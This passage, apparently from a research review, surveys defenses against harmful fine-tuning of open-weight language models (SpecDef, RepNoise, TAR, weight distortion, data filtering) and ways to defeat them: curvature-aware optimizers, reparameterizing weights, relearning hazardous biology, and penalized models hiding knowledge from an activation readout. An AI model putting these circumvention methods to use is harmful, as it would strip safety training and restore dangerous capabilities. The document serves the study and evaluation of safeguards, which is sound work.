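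Optimizers that adjust for curvature only partly overcame the defense when Rosati and colleagues tried three of them on a language model. Two mostly failed even with α at 1,000. The third, Muon, relearned the material in about 140 updates at that setting with its best learning rate, but it collapsed once α reached 100,000. In the three-weight example, giving c its own learning rate of 1 would solve the problem in a single update. The task may be harder in a language model because, in an analysis of a small network, the sharpest curvature lay in interactions between different weights, which many of these optimizers ignore to save computing time.

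### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their own approach cannot stop an informed attacker. The proof has two parts.

The first part shows that a defender must change the weight matrices to raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged. It assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions (the fixed nonlinear steps between layers) that do not amplify differences and have small first and second derivatives. Common networks roughly satisfy these assumptions, and the researchers argue that the result extends to attention layers and other standard components.

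The second part gives the attacker's cost. Suppose that a network has n layers and that M is its largest singular value. By adding at most (k − 1)n layers, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

without changing what the network computes. For example, if M is one million and k is 3, the largest singular value falls to 100 and the attacker adds at most twice as many layers as the network had. The attacker's cost is linear in k, but the benefit is exponential. The defender can multiply M by a thousand for almost nothing, and this adds only a fixed amount to the attacker's bill.

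The researchers tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 updates. Applying SpecDef to all its layers increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Restoring fast training then required a model about 4 times larger again when α was 100,000, about 6 times larger when it was one million and about 10 times larger when it was ten million. However, the memory use and parameter count they report for the last case imply a factor closer to 6. Each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They concede that an attacker who examines the weights can reverse SpecDef itself more directly, so these figures are closer to the resources needed to defeat a well-hidden version.

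They conclude that controlling the convergence rate can't give security against an adversary. The theorem supports this for any method that works by rewriting the same function with higher curvature. Their broader claim, that every method of slowing harmful training is open to the same attack, also assumes that defenses based on bad minima or weight distance can't work. They base that assumption on earlier studies, not a proof. The theorem also concerns unlimited increases in curvature, and it doesn't rule out a defense that achieves a modest slowdown in some other way.

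Rosati and colleagues found that RepNoise, TAR and the other earlier defenses, unlike SpecDef, leave the model's singular values close to those of the original. They suspect that these methods instead make the harmful loss unusually flat along the directions that matter to the attacker, and they state that their theory does not rule out such defenses as a class.

### The same function, written differently

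Neural network theorists have known about this problem for years. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that for common networks one can construct an equivalent model in a region of the loss as sharp as one likes. The equivalent model does just as well on new data, so sharpness in this sense can't explain why trained networks work well on new data. Some theorists had hoped it would, because training ends in flat regions. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for weight distance, and *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises the issue for measurements of internal states. SpecDef greatly enlarges the activations between a treated layer and the layer that compensates for it, so activation distance measured there would be large even though behavior is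 unchanged.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, describe what rewriting does to training. Suppose that a matrix A turns the original weights θ into equivalent weights Aθ. Running gradient descent on the new weights then has the same effect as running

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η P ∇f(θₜ), where P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ

on the original ones. In the three-weight example, P divides the learning rate for a by 10,000 and multiplies the learning rate for b by 10,000. The second version is therefore the first version with an absurd learning rate for one weight, which forces the attacker to lower all the rates together.

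Rewriting a model's weights can speed up an attack as well as slow it down. At the lowest learning rate, the RepNoise model was still almost harmless after 2,597 updates of harmful fine-tuning, with a score of 0.098. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to it at too weak a setting, the function at release stayed the same, but the score reached about 0.7 after some 40 updates and the model did not collapse. This is probably because a moderate increase in curvature makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. It affects an attack much as a higher learning rate does, and higher learning rates weakened the same defenses in the earlier experiments.

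Rosati, Carbo and colleagues applied the idea to a more promising safeguard, filtering training data. They used two models of 6.9 billion parameters from the Deep Ignorance project, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without hazardous biology. They rescaled weights in the attention layers, which left each model's outputs unchanged, and then fine-tuned all the versions in the same way on the biology questions. Each version had three runs of 293 updates.

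| Model | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slower | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to be faster | 125 | 54.0% |

The unfiltered model became slower to train than the filtered one although it had lost none of its knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's resistance is an artifact of its parameterization. Their data don't fully support this. They tested accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original gap between 125 and 150 updates is a single testing interval, and all the runs used the same learning rate. On new questions, the faster version of the filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered model. A fair comparison would also use the fastest version of each model,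 but they didn't look for a faster version of the unfiltered one. The experiment does show that comparing the released versions is unreliable, and that some of the protection may disappear if an attacker reparameterizes the model before fine-tuning it.

They found a larger effect in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. After they taught it to distinguish two news categories and then scrubbed this ability, relearning took 252 updates on average, compared with 75 for a model that had never been taught the categories. The scrubbed model would therefore pass the standard for removal given earlier. But in one of the scrubbed models, rescaling the attention weights cut relearning from 280 updates to 25, which would fail that standard, even though the rescaling did not change the model's behavior. This is only one run, and the researchers did not rescale the model that had never been taught the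 categories, which might also have learned faster as a result.

Conversely, a model with no information about a task may learn it in one update. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give an example in which the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs ax. When a = 0, the output is always 0, so it carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

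### What this means for measuring behavior

The two versions of the three-weight model behave the same way in all circumstances, so they have the same propensities, yet one needs 7 updates to change and the other needs 46,000. Curvature and steps to recovery therefore cannot by themselves measure propensity. A developer who reports that a model is now thousands of updates away from harmful behavior may have changed what the model is inclined to do, or may only have changed its weights in a way that leaves its behavior the same.

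The same is largely true of capability. If capability includes what a model can do after fine-tuning, SpecDef arguably reduces what an attacker with ordinary tools can get out of the model. But the knowledge remains accessible to anyone who can reach it without training, as it did in the Llama-3 model that still answered half of the hazardous questions.

A better measure could avoid this problem. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) shows that ordinary sharpness can take almost any value when the same function is rewritten with different weights, but that sharpness stays the same if movement is measured by the resulting change in the model's predictions. Such a measure would not register a rewriting as a change in behavior. But it would be less useful for predicting an ordinary attack, because the attacker's optimizer works with the weights as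 they are. It could also fail to track propensity for other reasons.

D, the length of the attacker's shortest route, avoids the problem if rewriting the model counts as part of a procedure, because equivalent versions that the attacker can easily convert into each other then have about the same D. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove a related result. If a guaranteed minimum number of updates depends only on something that rewriting doesn't change, such as the information in a model's outputs, it can't exceed the number needed for the equivalent version that is fastest to fine-tune. A defender who tests only the released version may therefore overestimate the protection.

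### Friction against careless or unskilled users

SpecDef can still prevent accidental misuse, and Rosati and colleagues also suggest it as protection against automated training that happens to reward unsafe behavior. Many people who download a model follow a standard recipe and would not know why it failed. The added size may also deter some deliberate attackers. SpecDef can double a model with 8 billion parameters to 16 billion, and if the factor of 6 held for that model, the attacker would have to train one with nearly 100 billion. Most hobbyists could not do that, though Rosati and colleagues accept that it would not stop a government.

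The main difficulty with this reply is that SpecDef also blocks harmless training. If a hospital tried to adapt the model to its own records, the model would collapse just as it would for an attacker. The hospital can't accidentally weaken the refusals, but only because it can't fine-tune the model at all, so it will probably choose a different one. A developer could also prevent fine-tuning by keeping the weights private, although releasing them with SpecDef would still let people run and inspect the model on their own machines.

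Other researchers try to raise the obstacle only for harmful tasks. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, developed the mathematics for linear models and tested the resulting method on deeper networks as well. Nguyen and colleagues adapt the idea to large language models. Their method, BECON, combines a high condition number for the harmful loss with a plateau around the released weights. To create the plateau, it penalizes the amount by which one small step along the harmful gradient would lower the harmful loss. For a step of length ρ, this amount is approximately

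ρ ‖∇f(θ)‖

so the training pushes the harmful gradient toward zero. Nguyen and colleagues report that this protects against harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the ability to learn harmless tasks, which would remove the most serious practical objection to SpecDef. But a small gradient also depends on how the model is written. In an experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, shrinking one fixed part of a small classifier made the gradient almost vanish and stopped recovery within 500 updates, yet a correspondingly higher learning rate would have restored the original speed exactly. A plateau can therefore slow an attacker only if something else, such as high curvature in another direction, prevents them from taking larger steps.

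## Whether measured distance predicts recovery, and what happens when it is trained for

A defender can raise curvature or weight distance without changing what a model does, but most unlearning methods aren't designed to do this, so the distances they produce may still predict which models will relearn quickly. Researchers have tested several measures as predictors, and some have also trained models to score better on them. This training made some models harder to attack and others easier.

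### The best case for weight distance

Weight distance predicted recovery best in a study of small image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten classes. They then tried to make it forget 500 photographs of unusual airplanes. They avoided typical airplanes because a classifier labels those correctly whether or not it was trained on them. A retain-only model, trained without the 500 photographs, labeled just under half of them correctly.

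Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on these photographs down to about 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on only the other photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% in some of the unlearned models but stayed near 50% in the retain-only model. A standard privacy test, which classifies photographs by whether they were in the training data, did not predict this recovery. For SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, the test was right 51.6% of the time, which is about chance.

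The weights were more informative. The twelve unlearning methods moved the network very different distances from the original. Methods that moved it only slightly, such as SCRUB and circuit breakers, were easy to reverse, and the two that moved it furthest were among the most resistant. The loss barrier between the original and the resulting model showed a similar pattern. It was high for the retain-only model, present for some moderately resistant methods, and absent for SCRUB.

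The resistance may come from how the methods train, and a large weight distance may only be a side effect. SCRUB and circuit breakers train on the photographs to be forgotten and push the network's outputs or activations on them away from the original network's. Most of the resistant methods don't use those photographs. They shrink or disturb the weights and keep training on the other photographs, so the network loses what that training doesn't reinforce.

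### Training for weight distance

Siddiqui and colleagues built three new methods around these measurements. *Weight distortion* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the photographs it should keep. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about

0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66

*Weight distance regularization* rewards distance directly. It minimizes

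L_retain(θ) − c ‖θ − θ₀‖

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, L_retain for the loss on the photographs to keep, and c for a positive constant. *Connectivity-based fine-tuning* aims for a loss barrier instead. It keeps the loss on the kept photographs low at θ and raises the loss at the midpoint between θ and θ₀.

The attack again used only the kept photographs. The two methods that increase weight distance resisted it much better than most earlier methods did. The table compares weight distortion with an older method called catastrophic forgetting, which fine-tunes on the kept photographs while steadily shrinking the weights.

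| Method | Passes of unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten photographs, before attack | After attack | Accuracy on new photographs, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight distortion worked after a single pass through the data, which matters because 100 passes took 2.5 hours, nearly as long as the roughly three hours needed to train the original network. But accuracy on the forgotten photographs still ended roughly ten points above the retain-only model's, so the method falls short of the standard for removal. It also lowered accuracy on new photographs by three or four points. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, across all the methods, the most resistant networks were the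 least accurate.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger loss barrier than other methods but moved the weights relatively little. It was less resistant than the two distance methods on the ten-class photographs, although it did well on a harder 100-class set. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that weight distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does.

The two defenses borrowed from language models, circuit breakers and TAR, did badly. Networks unlearned with circuit breakers recovered almost completely. The researchers applied TAR on top of three other methods, which took about nine hours and added no resistance to any of them. Weight distance regularization, applied on top of the same three methods, strengthened two of them, and the third was already resistant. These results don't show how well TAR protects a language model, because the researchers had to adapt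 it to a much smaller network and a different task.

The distance methods did not fully succeed either. Weight distance regularization failed on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18. Siddiqui and colleagues had reused the ResNet-18 settings and suspect that these were unsuitable, but they did not show that better settings would fix the problem. On a set of larger photographs, the same method left accuracy on the photographs to be forgotten at 84.4% before any attack, compared with 67.5% for the retain-only model. The attack then lowered it to 73.9%. The method therefore resisted recovery, but it had not made the network forget much before the attack.

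The classifier experiments also used only a single, low learning rate for the attack. Training for longer made little difference to the most resistant networks, but higher learning rates quickly broke TAR in language models, and these experiments do not rule out the same weakness in classifiers.

### Weight distance in language models

Chen and colleagues tested whether weight distance also predicts recovery in language models. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Because no real text mentions these authors, researchers can teach a model about all of them, make it unlearn some, and compare it with one taught only about the rest.

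Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models on both the forgotten and the retained material. They then computed the rank correlation between the versions' recovery and their weight distance from the original. The correlation is +1 if the version with the larger distance always recovers more, −1 if it always recovers less, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For a good measure of resistance, it should be close to −1.

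| | Weight distance | Weight distance, without FRP models | FRAG | FRAG, without FRP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion parameters | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

Chen and colleagues developed both FRP, an unlearning method, and FRAG, an alternative to weight distance. Without the FRP models, weight distance barely predicted recovery, and in the larger model the correlation had the wrong sign.

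FRAG measures which weights moved. Let D hold the squared change in each weight, F the importance of each weight for the forgotten material, and R its importance for the retained material. Then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The score is high if the changes fall mainly on weights that matter for the forgotten material and not for the rest. Fine-tuning on retained text should leave such changes mostly intact. In a simple layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input activation, so if that activation is close to zero on retained text, fine-tuning on that text can hardly move the weight. An attacker who also has the forgotten material can reactivate the input, but FRAG still predicted recovery under that attack.

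FRAG's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. FRP and one other method set selected weights to zero, which moves the model much further than ordinary fine-tuning does and gives much higher FRAG scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes these two kinds of method far better than it ranks methods that use ordinary fine-tuning. FRP also lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 78.8% to 66.8%.

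In the same 14-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues showed that the weights can move a large distance with little loss of knowledge. They added random noise that moved the weights about as far as FRP did. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of questions about hacking correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original. Fine-tuning on other material did not raise this score, so a test that measured only the increase would have rated the model as resistant, even though it had almost no lost knowledge to recover.

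Some language-model results do agree with the classifier study. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method changed the weights more than two competing methods did and was harder to reverse. But the three methods differ in many respects, so this is weak evidence that the greater distance made the change harder to reverse.

### Reading forgotten names from the activations

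Activations offer another way to estimate how close a model still is to its old knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 published models that had unlearned part of TOFU with eight methods. Its score, J-Access, measures how often a forgotten author's name is still present inside a model that does not output it.

They ask each model questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep only the questions for which the model does not produce the name itself. They then take activations h from the middle and later layers and estimate which words these activations would lead to:

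word scores = W · Norm(J h)

J is a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers, averaged over ordinary text. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is its output layer. A question counts as a hit if any part of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring words or word fragments at any of the chosen layers and positions.

A model that never learned about the author will sometimes score a hit by chance, so Song and colleagues place the hit rate A on a scale between two reference models:

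J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_retain-only) / (A_original − A_retain-only)

Suppose the original model scores 80 hits in 100 questions, the retain-only model 20 and the unlearned model 50. J-Access is then (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retain-only model, and a score of 1 means it matches the original.

The median among the 398 models was 0.69, and 85% had a higher hit rate than the retain-only model. Many of these models had passed the usual tests of forgetting, which examine only outputs.

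To see whether the score predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned selected models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its gains from theirs. J-Access before the attack had a correlation of +0.35 with the extent of recovery and −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery, so models with higher scores tended to recover in fewer updates.

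The correlation with extent is modest, but it remained after controlling for how well the models had forgotten and how useful they still were (+0.33), and when comparing only models unlearned with the same method (+0.45). The correlation was +0.71 for a version of the score that counts words from the answers as well as names. However, it was only +0.18 among models that had passed the benchmark's test of forgetting, which are the models a developer would consider releasing.

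J-Access could not predict which facts would recover. Given one fact that recovered and one that did not, the score identified the recovered one 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the version, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so training on a few authors reopens it for all. This would explain why the score works for whole models and not for single facts, but they did not test it.

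### Minimizing the score

If a low J-Access score goes with slow recovery, a developer might try to train for a low score. Song and colleagues did this by modifying an unlearning method to penalize the readout. They compared two penalty weights with no penalty, using three random seeds for each setting.

They also needed a check that the training did not target, and used a causal test from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. The test runs the original model on a question about forgotten material and replaces its activations at one layer with those of another model. If the replacement activations lack the knowledge, the original model's later layers can no longer find it, and the probability of the correct answer falls. Let Δ₁ be the fall in log-probability when the activations come from the retain-only model, and Δ₂ the fall when they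 come from the unlearned model. The score for that layer is

Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and the depth score is an average over the layers where Δ₁ exceeds a small threshold, with more weight on layers where it is large. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as the retain-only model's.

Lee and colleagues checked the test on models whose training history they knew. A model trained without half of the forgotten material scored 0.50, and one trained without a tenth of it scored 0.15. The test correctly ranked pairs of models, one trained with the material and one without, 97% of the time. But if a model keeps the knowledge in a form that the original model's later layers cannot read, such as the rotated activations described earlier, the test will wrongly rate it as deeply unlearned.

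The table lists the penalized models first, then models from the published collection that the depth test rated as deeply or shallowly unlearned. GradDiff raises the loss on the material to be forgotten and lowers it on the rest. IdkDPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | General usefulness | Recovery after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
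| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.025 |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.800 |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.000 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 0.695 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.020 |

The penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but recovery rose from 0.283 to 0.387 and the depth score hardly changed. Among models not trained with this penalty, a very low J-Access went with almost no recovery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since a correlation that holds among ordinary models can disappear when training targets the measure directly.

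Song and colleagues conclude that the penalized models learned to hide the knowledge from the readout. That would explain why a lower score brought no benefit, but not why the knowledge became easier to recover, since moving it should leave it about as recoverable as before. The penalty may have interfered with the unlearning, or it may have caused damage that reduced general usefulness and that fine-tuning could repair. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The penalty also had only a limited effect on J-Access, so the results do not show what would happen if J-Access fell close to zero.

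The depth score does not fully predict recovery either. The IdkDPO models scored 0.81, only slightly above the penalized models, yet their recovery was 0.020. J-Access predicted recovery better in that comparison. Song and colleagues recommend using internal measures alongside output tests and actual attacks, and not as training targets unless independent tests confirm the benefit.

### Loss paths and scattered activations

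Measurements of the route between two models have so far been less useful as predictors. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, looked for paths between pairs of unlearned models along which the model stays good at retained material and bad at forgotten material. Some paths were straight. Others were curves of the form

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ₁₂ + t² θ₂

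where θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two models, t runs from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the control point θ₁₂ to keep the path smooth.

Smooth paths were common, especially in larger models, but behavior could still vary along them. On one such path, forgetting and general ability barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage moved from one end of its scale to the other.

Cheng and Amiri also examined models along the straight line in weight space from the original model to an unlearned one. For much of the way the model behaved like the original, and most of the forgetting occurred in particular stretches. Its ability to repeat texts word for word faded before its knowledge of their content did. A model's weights can therefore move far before it forgets much, which is another reason weight distance is hard to interpret.

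Cheng and Amiri found that barriers can indicate how hard material is to unlearn. The highest barrier between unlearned models was 18.5 on material that another study had classified as hard to unlearn, compared with 10.3 on easy material. But they report no correlation between barriers and recovery. In the one relearning test they describe, they averaged the weights of several models along a smooth path, and the resulting model withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text much better than a model unlearned in the usual way. Resistance accompanied a smooth path in that test, but a barrier in the classifier study by Siddiqui and colleagues. The findings are compatible because Cheng and Amiri measured paths between two unlearned models, while Siddiqui and colleagues measured paths from an unlearned model to the original.

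The connection to a retain-only model may be more promising. Of the methods that Cheng and Amiri tested, only NPO, which trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable, produced a model with a smooth straight path to it. NPO also had a median J-Access of 0.00 in the study by Song and colleagues, the lowest of the eight methods. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the NPO model recovered less than models from the other three methods that did not set weights to zero. The three studies used different NPO models, so this agreement is only suggestive. Measuring such a path also requires a retain-only model.

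Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, examined a different property of activations. They give a model a question about, say, Harry Potter and the same question with invented names, then subtract one set of activations from the other. If the model knows the subject, the differences for many questions should point in similar directions. If it does not, they should scatter. For difference vectors of length 1 with average cosine similarity c, the average squared distance between them is

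2 − 2c

which is 0 when they all point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles on average. Peleg and colleagues call such scattering *activation fragmentation*. In all ten models they tested, it was lower for Harry Potter than for the invented authors of TOFU.

Fragmentation moderately predicted recovery after unlearning, but the direction depended on the attack. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, more fragmentation correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51). More scatter on related measures correlated with more recovery when the attacker optimized a string of text (+0.45) or altered the activations (+0.48). The correlation reached −0.89 for one layer, but that was the best result from a search over many layers and was based on only 15 models.

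Peleg and colleagues suggest that an attack through examples needs one coherent direction, while the other attacks can exploit scattered ones. They have not tested this explanation. None of their attacks changes the weights, so the results do not show whether fragmentation predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

### Why training for distance helped in one case and backfired in the other

Training for weight distance made image classifiers more resistant, but training for a low J-Access score made language models less resistant. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to explain the opposite results, though some possible explanations have more support than others.

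Siddiqui and colleagues found that a defense's success depended on which quantity it was trained to increase. They compared several on the same network, with the same forgotten photographs and the same attack. Pushing the weights away from the original worked, pushing the activations away with circuit breakers failed, and raising the loss barrier gave mixed results.

The explanation is still a conjecture. Small changes to a model can lower a readout such as J-Access by moving a name out of the top ten. But when noise disturbs all the weights, the network has to relearn much of its ability from the retained data, which contains nothing that restores the forgotten photographs. If this is right, the relearning makes the model resist recovery and also increases the measured distance as a side effect.

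*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) fits this explanation. It trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of a language model that has unlearned something. The new network was significantly harder to retrain than the unlearned model. It had never contained the forgotten knowledge, so it had no old weights from which retraining could recover that knowledge.

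*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its 50 runs, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning that happened after general performance had dropped by as little as 0.1%, while unlearning without such damage lasted. This suggests that damage makes unlearning easier to reverse. The result may still be consistent with the success of weight distortion, because that method repairs the damage before the attack begins, leaving less for an attacker's training to repair. But none of these studies tested this explanation by varying damage and repair separately.

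There is only indirect evidence on whether model size affects these results. Weight distance regularization failed on a classifier twice the size, and weight distance predicted recovery less well in language models with 3 billion parameters than in those with 1 billion. But unsuitable settings could explain the classifier result, and two sizes of language model are too few to establish a trend. Even the smaller language models have about 90 times as many weights as ResNet-18.

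Both studies had a retain-only model as an exact reference, so its presence cannot explain why their results differ. The researchers used it to distinguish recovery from fresh learning, but not to guide the training. Someone who trains a large model to increase its measured distance from hazardous biology would usually have no such reference, and might not notice if the training had backfired.

The kind of attack can clearly change the verdict on a model, but it is unclear whether it explains this difference. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a forgotten answer a model could complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU scored 0.054 on average before any attack. Fine-tuning on retained material raised this to 0.123, and fine-tuning on forgotten material raised it to 0.139. When they fine-tuned on both together, it reached 0.755, while the retain-only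 model reached only 0.082. The main attack on the classifiers used retained photographs, whereas Song and colleagues trained on some of the forgotten authors. But Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 forgotten photographs in some tests, and their distance methods still did better than the others.

The material being forgotten also differs. An unusual photograph has little connection with the rest of the training data, so a network can lose it without losing much else. Hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science, so keeping the science may preserve some of the hazardous knowledge. Weight distance may therefore be less useful in the models that worry developers most, but neither study tests this.

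Rosati and colleagues reject weight distance as a defense for large pretrained models, partly because gradient ascent had failed. In the classifier study, Siddiqui and colleagues also expect gradient ascent to give little resistance, so the two groups agree on that point. They also mean different things by distance. The classifier methods increase the distance from the original weights, whereas Rosati and colleagues are concerned with the distance to the nearest harmful solution.

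The noise experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest these studies come to testing weight distortion on a large language model. It used a fifth as much noise as weight distortion did, applied to only part of the network, followed by a single pass of fine-tuning on retained material. Accuracy on the hacking questions fell by less than five points in total. More noise might have erased more, but it would also have destroyed more general ability. Siddiqui and colleagues could restore their classifier's general ability because they had nearly all of its training data and a few hours of computing time. For a large language model, a comparable repair could take almost as much computation as training it again.

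## What the return of a behavior proves about what the model retained

Because measured distance is an unreliable guide to what a model has kept, researchers usually draw their conclusions from attacks. If fine-tuning quickly brings a behavior back, they infer that the defended model had it all along. The argument has three steps:

1. The behavior returned after little training.
2. So little training could not have taught the behavior to a model that lacked it.
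3. Therefore the defended model had kept it.

An attack can establish step 1. Step 2 is a claim about a different model, one without the behavior, and few attack studies train such a model to check. Yet the whole argument depends on it, as the standard rule for updating odds makes clear:

odds that the model kept it, after the attack = odds before × P(return | kept) / P(return | absent)

Suppose the odds that a model retained the behavior are even before an attack, and that a model which retained it would show it again after the attack 95% of the time. If a model without the behavior would reach the same score 5% of the time, the behavior's return raises the odds of retention to 19 to 1. If it would do so 90% of the time, the odds rise only to 1.06 to 1, so the attack is a poor test of retention.

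### Facts that the attack cannot teach

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an attack that is unlikely to restore a model's knowledge of facts that are absent from its weights. They divide the facts to be forgotten into two groups, fine-tune the unlearned model on one group, and test it on the other. The facts have to be independent. For example, knowing the dates of other events does not help anyone decide whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

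Their definition of removal is strict. Let Y be the correct answer to such a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Then U has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. On facts from the original training, these models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Guessing contributes to this ratio. If the original scored 60% on four-choice questions, a model that had lost everything would still score 25%, which is 42% of the original's accuracy and far below 88%.

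The control experiment used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them was trained on four-fifths of the birthdays and scored at most 31.2% on the remaining fifth, so the attack teaches almost nothing about the birthdays it leaves out. Another model certainly still had the knowledge after unlearning, because it was taught the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers and made to unlearn them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered its accuracy to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

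The attack also worked on a model defended with RepNoise. After a wide search over learning rates, that model became as accurate as the original did under the same training.

Unlearning worked better on the birthdays, which the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, than on older facts. With two of the three methods, the attack recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from recent fine-tuning is superficial and easy to undo. Models also learn the facts in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, through fine-tuning, so TOFU may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

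Even when the test questions are carefully separated from the fine-tuning data, a model can learn from the fine-tuning how to answer them. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors, and it became significantly more accurate on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 was released before those authors were invented, so it couldn't have remembered them and must have picked up regularities in how the questions were written. An evaluator therefore has to subtract the gains that the same fine-tuning produces in a model that never knew the material, as Song and colleagues did when they tested J-Access.

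Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about attacks through the prompt. An optimized string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, and specifying the right answer to 55% of the roughly 1,300 hazardous biology questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could encode the answers that an earlier attack appeared to recover. But the attackers optimized their string on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have come to encode the answers to the rest.

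Sometimes there is so little training that step 2 doesn't need a control. Feng and colleagues cite work by Jakub Łucki and others on a model trained with RMU to unlearn hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on just five samples of permitted material raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples might teach a model how to answer multiple-choice questions, but they can't contain hundreds of facts about pathogens.

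### Deep Ignorance as a control

The proper control for hazardous knowledge in a large language model is a model trained from scratch without that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

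O'Brien and colleagues also had to change the test, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the standard hazardous biology questions. They used a subset of 868 questions, which excludes any that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone. They also added a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and researchers compare how probable it finds each answer.

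The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous topics, for about 10,000 updates. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as unfiltered models with circuit breakers did.

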